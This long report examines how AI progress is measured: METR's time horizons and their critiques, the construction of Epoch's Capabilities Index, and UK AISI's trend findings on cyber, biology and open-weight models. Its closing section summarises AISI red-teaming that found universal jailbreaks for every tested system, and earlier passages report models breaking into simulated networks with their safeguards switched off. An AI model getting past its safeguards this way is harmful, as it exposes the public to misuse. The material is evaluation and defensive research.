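The update also tested models on work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Both tasks need the kind of judgement that AI research requires, for instance in choosing what to study next.

Models did worse here than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. But the same article says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a model could meet the bar without producing useful evaluations.

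One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm. METR's standard tasks all have checkable answers, so a horizon of a working week may not carry over to research planning. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on the hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often comments on AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

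### Whether each doubling is the same size

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, the same for every system, and let the data determine its shape:

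log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f were a straight line, this formula would be METR's with the same β for every system.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on results they had not used for fitting, and the curves predicted success better than the straight-line version did.

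Version 1.1 gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 60 minutes, so most of the rise between them lies in the flat stretch, where each doubling takes a smaller gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but equal distances on the graph do not represent equal gains in ability, and the slope in one period is a poor guide to how much effort produced the slope in another.

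### How much the human timings matter

Critics also object that METR has timed too few people. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the human times for 21 tasks. In version 1.1, experts estimated 29% of the human times. Timings are scarcest for the long tasks that decide the newest models' scores, where METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR acknowledges this weakness and has tried to measure it. In the March note, it calculates that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of about three. The times for the tasks that look longest are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

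*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) examined how these errors affect the trend. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

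An error in the human working times changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. If METR's professionals all worked at half the speed they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but every point on the graph would move up by the same distance and the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler suggests an error that could change the slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and cause the graph to understate the growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

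The doubling time is less robust to a change of tasks. Changing them in version 1.1 shortened it by a fifth for models released since 2023. A time horizon is better evidence of how fast AI is improving on one set of tasks than of the exact length of task a model can do.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to avoid the shortage of human timings by predicting them from AI models' performance. This would be much cheaper because new benchmarks would not need their own human studies. But the prediction works only if human time is steadily related to difficulty for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian found almost no such relation for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

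### How far the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite way to succeed, while real work is usually messier. Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on neater ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and neater halves of the set. This pattern may not hold outside METR's suite, where even the messier tasks are neat enough for a program to score. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

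Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real open-source projects. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. They suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates may be too low for the easier tasks, which would make the growth look faster than it is.

A third test used repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore have an even chance of completing work that takes an experienced colleague 7 to 24 minutes.

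The most recent criticism of METR's graph is Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons forecasters would expect from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the graph badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice.

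The direction of this finding is credible, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The size is less certain. Naam converts scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, so any error in the conversion becomes part of the gap. If the companies count the time of employees who know the project well, that alone could produce a factor of 5 to 18. Some of the workplace tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

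The suite is also limited because it consists mostly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR does not claim that its horizons apply elsewhere. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Any report of a horizon should therefore name the field, as with the cyber horizons that the UK AI Security Institute calculates from its own tasks.

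## How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models from different years using mostly existing test scores, whereas METR had to write its own tasks and pay professionals to time them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, started the index in 2025. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the first version drew on nearly 40 benchmarks.

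Epoch needs many benchmarks because each one distinguishes between models only within a narrow range of ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is much better. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks.

Models of different ages also rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. Developers drop old benchmarks once they saturate, and few people run new benchmarks on old models. Epoch's first dataset covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

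### Capability, difficulty and slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The team came from Epoch and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. They adapted item response theory, which is used to score NAEP. In this theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Chess sites do something similar when they rate puzzles as well as players.

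Ho and colleagues put a model in place of the person and a whole benchmark in place of the question:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but it saturates quickly.

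Ho and colleagues don't have human completion times to measure difficulty, so they estimate capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty on large values, called regularisation, keeps estimates based on little data from becoming extreme. The calculation takes a few seconds.

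Ordinary item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no other published results. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, because a benchmark split into two similar halves would count about twice as much.

### Three models and two benchmarks

Here is a small invented example:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
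|---|---|---|
| Larch | 50% | not taken |
| Maple | 88% | 27% |
| Oak | not taken | 73% |

Four scores are too few to estimate the slopes, so assume that both are 1. Set the difficulty of the easy test to 0. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Larch scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 0.
2. Maple's 88% puts it 2 units above the easy test, so its capability is 2.
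3. Maple's 27% puts it 1 unit below the hard test, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3.
4. Oak's 73% puts it 1 unit above the hard test, so its capability is 4.

Larch and Oak never took the same test, yet they are now 4 units apart on one scale. The formula also predicts that Larch would score about 5% on the hard test and Oak would score 98% on the easy one. Anyone who can still run the two models can check those predictions.

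Oak's position depends entirely on Maple, the only model that took both tests. If Maple had scored 50% on the hard test, the hard test's difficulty would be 2 and Oak's capability 3, although Oak had not changed. If Maple had skipped the hard test, no model would connect the two tests, and Oak and the hard test could move up or down the scale together without changing any predicted score. The program would still print a number for Oak, but it would come from the regularisation penalty rather than the data. To get enough overlap, Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

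Even with a good link, the data fix the scale only up to a shift and a stretch. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The predictions also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is multiplied by 10 and every slope is divided by 10. Oak's 4 is twice Maple's 2, but after a shift of 10 they become 14 and 12, so the scale can't show that Oak is "twice as capable" as Maple.

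Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One unit on the paper's scale corresponds to about 24 points on the index.

### How well one number predicts the scores

The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, using some models to fit the relationship and others to check it. The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

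The estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overstates how hard these benchmarks are. Data from before 2023 are also sparse, and the main analysis leaves them out.

The best models have improved by an average of 0.55 units (about 13 index points) a year since 2023. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The average therefore doesn't depend on any one test.

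### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. When they simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, it detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. However, in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it found an acceleration in spring 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Because false alarms were so common in the simulations, this result justifies further investigation but is not strong evidence that progress sped up.

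Epoch looked further. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch fitted a line with one bend to these 17 points. The bend fell on 8 April 2024, and the speed rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The uncertainty is considerable:

| Estimate | Best value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
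| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two speeds | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch connects the speed-up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the interval for the bend. The fitting method may explain this, because Epoch's bent line has to be continuous, so a sudden jump in September would pull the bend earlier.

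Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for such a jump. It compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts results up to six months ahead. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. Epoch also checked that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster.

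The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

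### Changes to the index in 2026

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Its trend line projected a score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, at the top of that interval.

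The method had changed in the meantime or was about to. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical model that gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and lets Epoch compare two AI models directly. Comparing the 174 with the September line therefore requires knowing which method produced it. Tim H (2026) objects to the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The likely difficulty is that an S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Replacing that score with 99% puts the AI model 4.6 units above a benchmark with a slope of 1, while replacing it with 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

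Many models now come with several settings for how long they reason. Epoch used to score these settings separately, but earlier in the year it began using the model's best result on each benchmark, as Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reported. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside reconstruction, describes the same rule but treats each setting as a separate test-taker.

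Taking the best result suits a measure of capability, since capability is the most a model can do. But the best setting can differ between benchmarks, so the final score may describe a combination of settings that nobody can use at once. Luck also tends to inflate the best of several results. If four settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 2 points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. Models with more settings get more chances at a lucky score, which probably favours recent models slightly.

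Old scores also move whenever Epoch adds data, because the program estimates everything together. Here are five models in the analysis that ended in December 2025 and in the data of September 2026:

| Model | Data to December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

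Most of the changes are small, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro swapped places. Two scores can be safely compared only if they come from the same edition.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, produced by a company that tests models independently, averages each model's results on a set of benchmarks. This average is easier to understand than Epoch's estimate and doesn't require inferring how difficult each test is. But the company replaces the set from time to time under a new version number, and scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Building a longer series requires linking the versions through models that have scores on both.

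### Selective reporting

Some ECI scores come from developers, who can choose which results to publish. A model needs only four scores to enter the index, so a developer could gain a lot by publishing only its four best. Epoch AI counters this by running some benchmarks itself (five of the 38 in the 2025 dataset) and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which include poor results as well as good ones.

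Developers can also train their models towards particular tests. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards on which at least one leading developer had published a score with those on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress. Random splits often produced differences nearly as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37.

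This is only mildly reassuring, because the test covered just 19 benchmarks and a published score is a rough sign that a developer has trained for a benchmark. It also covered models in general, so it could miss a few developers who train for benchmarks more than the rest. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the closed ones.

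### One number for many abilities

The formula gives each model a single capability value, which assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. This is roughly true of the benchmarks in the index, or the predictions would be much worse. Ho and colleagues found a pattern in the exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch had earlier analyzed much the same data and found a second dimension, which it named "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

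Epoch now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an example in which the order of two models depends on the subject:

| Model | General | Software engineering |
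|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set the record in mathematics, with 170. A general index with more coding tests and fewer mathematics tests might have put Fable 5.1 first.

The mix of tests can also change how fast progress appears to be. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. On that version, Claude Mythos Preview showed about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put the same model on the ordinary trend of Epoch's index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic uses more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics largely determines the top of Epoch's scale.

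### Whether the points are all the same size

A more basic objection is that a point may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. On the Celsius scale, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals in this sense. If that is right, a statement such as "progress nearly doubled in speed" compares gains measured in a unit whose size may vary.

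The spacing on the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. Yet the two curves disagree about which improvements are equal. For a test with a slope of 1:

| Improvement in score | On the S-shaped curve | On the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 unit | 23 points |
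| 73% to 88% | 1 unit | 15 points |
| 88% to 95% | 1 unit | 7 points |

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because it would not change the broad picture. The larger problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If AI improves steadily but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, scores on each new benchmark will climb faster than scores on the old ones did. Either faster progress or tests with steeper curves could explain this, and the fit can separate the two explanations only by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores give only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

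Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the regularisation penalty. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. METR's suite similarly switches from very short tasks to longer software tasks, and its trend bends at about that point. METR and Epoch may therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share a flaw. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer tests may really be steeper and the fit may have allowed for that correctly.

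Epoch says in its FAQ that the scale is linear. A gain of 10 points should "in theory" be as impressive between 100 and 110 as between 140 and 150, although other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. This restates the assumption without testing it, and the one comparison with people's impressions did not support it. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6 units and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, but many people found the earlier gain more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later gain seem smaller, or that sparse early data skewed the estimates.

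The robustness checks are a better defence, but they don't address Lewis's main point. Dropping benchmarks at random leaves the same mixture of old and new tests, so the switch from old to new still happens at the same point. A single test that spans the whole period would be better evidence. WeirdML comes closest, and a straight line fits its scores best, as Lewis would expect. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and the test's unusual rules could also explain the straight line. The dispute will remain open until somebody runs more old models on the new tests.

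For now, the finding supports a narrower claim about test scores in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. If the S-shaped curve is roughly right, the odds that the best model correctly answers a question on a given benchmark now double in little more than half the time they took before 2024. This does not show that AI in general is becoming more capable at nearly twice the speed.

The two best-known graphs of AI progress also show that the apparent size of an improvement depends heavily on the unit. When the ECI began, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on Epoch's graph corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. In Lewis's figures, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6,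 a larger gain than all earlier models had made together. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither is enough to determine how big an improvement Opus 4.6 was.

### Claims that need only a ranking

Many useful claims survive the objection because they depend on the order of the models and not on the distances between them:

| Claim | Is a ranking enough? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the index | Yes |
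| GPT-4 led for almost a year | Yes |
| Kimi K3 is about four months behind the frontier | Yes |
| Progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024 | No |
| Fable 5.2 was a bigger advance than GPT-6 Astra | No |
| The best model will score 180 next year, and that is a large gain | No |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's lead as a record run. GPT-4 led from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook it at the end of February 2024. But the two models were only 0.3 points apart in Epoch's September data, and their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so GPT-4 may have led for longer.

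A lag in months can be calculated from the models' ranking and release dates, without knowing how much ability a point represents. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so the lag is a little over four months. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be about seven months at the lower score and just under three at the higher one.

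Counting places in the ranking, however, cannot replace the missing unit. Lewis points out that a company could reach the same best model in six months through one large upgrade or a hundred small ones. Counting places would make progress look a hundred times as fast with the small upgrades.

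## What the UK Frontier AI Trends Report measured over two years

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run its own tests on frontier AI systems since November 2023, whereas Epoch AI takes most of its scores from tests run by others. AISI at first shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) then brought together results from two years of testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025.

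The report covers more than 30 language models released between 2022 and October 2025, most of them at the frontier when they came out. AISI tested their skills in hacking, software, chemistry and biology, and how well their safeguards hold. AISI did nearly all of this testing itself, so differences between laboratories' methods matter less than in Epoch's index. It also keeps many of its tasks private, which makes them less likely than public benchmarks to leak into training data.

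AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also leaves the systems unnamed because it is meant to show trends, not compare companies. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the measurements.

Each model normally attempted each task 10 times. AISI averaged the success rates across tasks and calculated the standard error from how much they varied:

standard error = standard deviation of the tasks' success rates / √(number of tasks)

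More attempts at the same tasks don't make up for having few tasks. In July 2026, AISI compared old and new models on a set with 25 apprentice-level cyber tasks and 8 expert-level ones. If success rates had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across tasks, the standard error of the average would be 8 points for the apprentice tasks and 14 for the expert ones.

### Lines that follow the best model so far

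Most of the report's graphs show a line that rises in steps. At each date, its height is the best score of any tested model released by then. Here is an invented example:

| Release | System | Score | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Aspen | 40 | 40 |
| May | Beech | 34 | 40 |
| August | Hawthorn | 55 | 55 |
| November | Juniper | 48 | 55 |

The line doesn't show Beech or Juniper, but someone who buys the newest system in November gets one that scores 48, not 55. If Hawthorn's developer withdraws it, the line stays at 55 even though no system on the market scores that high. In a graph with several lines, each line may show a different system's score, so the top scores in hacking and biology may come from different models.

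A lucky score also stays in the line until a better one replaces it, so luck inflates the line much as it inflates the scores Epoch picks as the best of several settings. An error of a few points could explain a small rise, but not the report's main results, which are rises of about 40 points.

The dates can also mislead, because AISI plots each model at its first release date even when it tested a later version. If the later version was better, the chart overstates what the model could do at first release and understates the rate of progress.

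### Capability in December 2025

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks longer than an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
| Biology questions (experts: 38%) | about 23% (2022) | about 61% |

The cyber tasks involve skills such as finding weaknesses in code, and AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need. Its glossary defines apprentice level as one to three years of professional experience, but its list of milestones puts the figure below one year. In 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require a person to have at least ten years of experience.

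Experts estimated how long the software tasks would take a person. AISI also applied METR's time-horizon method to its cyber tasks and found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

The science tests are two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI's graph shows that models passed these baselines in the first quarter of 2024 for biology and the third quarter for chemistry.

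AISI's headline claim that models now beat the biology experts by "up to 60%" is relative to the experts' score of 38%. A score 60% higher is about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points. The questions cover many more techniques than a PhD does, so a model that beats the average expert would probably have a smaller lead over a specialist in each question's technique.

A model can answer questions correctly without being useful in a laboratory. AISI also had non-experts write laboratory protocols, which are instructions for experiments. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

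Models did much worse at complete cyberattacks. AISI tests this ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. AISI published results for the first three stages of one nine-stage range, and success rates were low on the second and third.

### How fast the cyber trend moved in 2026

AISI promised regular editions of the report, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 does not include a second edition. AISI has instead published separate measurements, and most of those that continue the 2025 trends are about cybersecurity.

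In December 2025, AISI put the doubling time of its cyber horizon at about eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, revised this to 4.7 months. The first graph goes back to early 2023, while the newer estimate begins with the reasoning models of late 2024, so some of the difference may come from the choice of starting date. The newer estimate was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

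Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends. The size of the gap is hard to measure because the task set had almost no tasks left that were difficult enough to test these models. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. METR had earlier run into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI also received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the version it had tested a few weeks earlier. The newer version completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A best-so-far line that plots Mythos Preview once, at its first release date, would not show that improvement.

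### How better tools can look like progress

In an experiment described in the 2025 report, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. The better scaffold also reached a success rate of 25% with only about 13% of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

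AISI's text reports the gain on the "development set", but according to the graph's caption, staff tuned the scaffold on separate tasks. If they tuned and scored it on the same tasks, the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

On the apprentice-level tasks, the best score rose by about 40 points in about 20 months, or 2 points a month. At that rate, a 10-point gain from a better scaffold would equal about five months of progress, though the scaffold experiment used different tasks. If a second edition used the better scaffold and reported a rise from 50% to 65%, two thirds of that rise could come from the scaffold. To find out, AISI would have to run an old model with the new scaffold, which is called a bridge study.

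AISI avoids this problem in its cyber horizons by keeping a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

However, a constant limit does not affect all models equally. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports what happened when researchers raised the limit to 50 million tokens:

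- The horizon at the frontier, for 80% success, went from about 2 hours to 14.
- The trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper.

Long tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of a high limit than older ones. If the same 60% applied to a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would fall to just under three months. Both trends come from a procedure that stayed the same from model to model, so readers need to know what the limit was as well as that it was constant. The effect also depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

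### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the time open-weight models lag behind closed ones shows how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available without safeguards. The 2025 report put this lag at four to eight months, using data from Artificial Analysis and METR.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months on AISI's own cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 2025 report's estimate of 4 to 8 months comes from other tests, so comparing the July figure with it would show almost no change.

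To allow comparison with older models, AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks as anchors. The open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the test with all 96 tasks and a larger token limit. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four months on the short tasks and almost seven months on the cyber ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the main range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber. The lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open-weight model available, in keeping with the best-so-far approach.

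AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is about four months, or five if measured to the release of the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

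### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI tested the newest models on it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger defences than earlier ones and, unlike them, no weak path planted for the model to find. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in November, after a pause in its highest-risk cyber tests described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

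Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain a useful test for much longer. The success rate on it went from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, so it can't show how large the improvement was. It also can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time. Recording time and cost keeps a test useful after the success rate saturates.

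AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures capability, not what a member of the public could do with the product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended company would be a harder target. Even so, a year earlier the models AISI tested struggled with the second stage of a weaker range.

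### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI tests safeguards by having experts look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The experts succeed when the model answers such requests about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The effort needed to break the safeguards varied between systems. The best-known result compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests that could help someone misuse biology. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the second had to be newly developed. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection that several companies had added.

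Comparing two systems does not establish a trend. AISI did not follow one product over time, and it found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some very recent systems. A different pair released six months apart might show no improvement, or a decline. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find.

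Even for these two systems, the factor of 40 is rough, because finding a way in depends partly on luck. In a simple model where an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work on a given system, an observed ratio of 40 from one timing per system is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 2 to about 760 (a 90% interval). The second system was very probably harder to break, but two timings are too few to tell how much harder.

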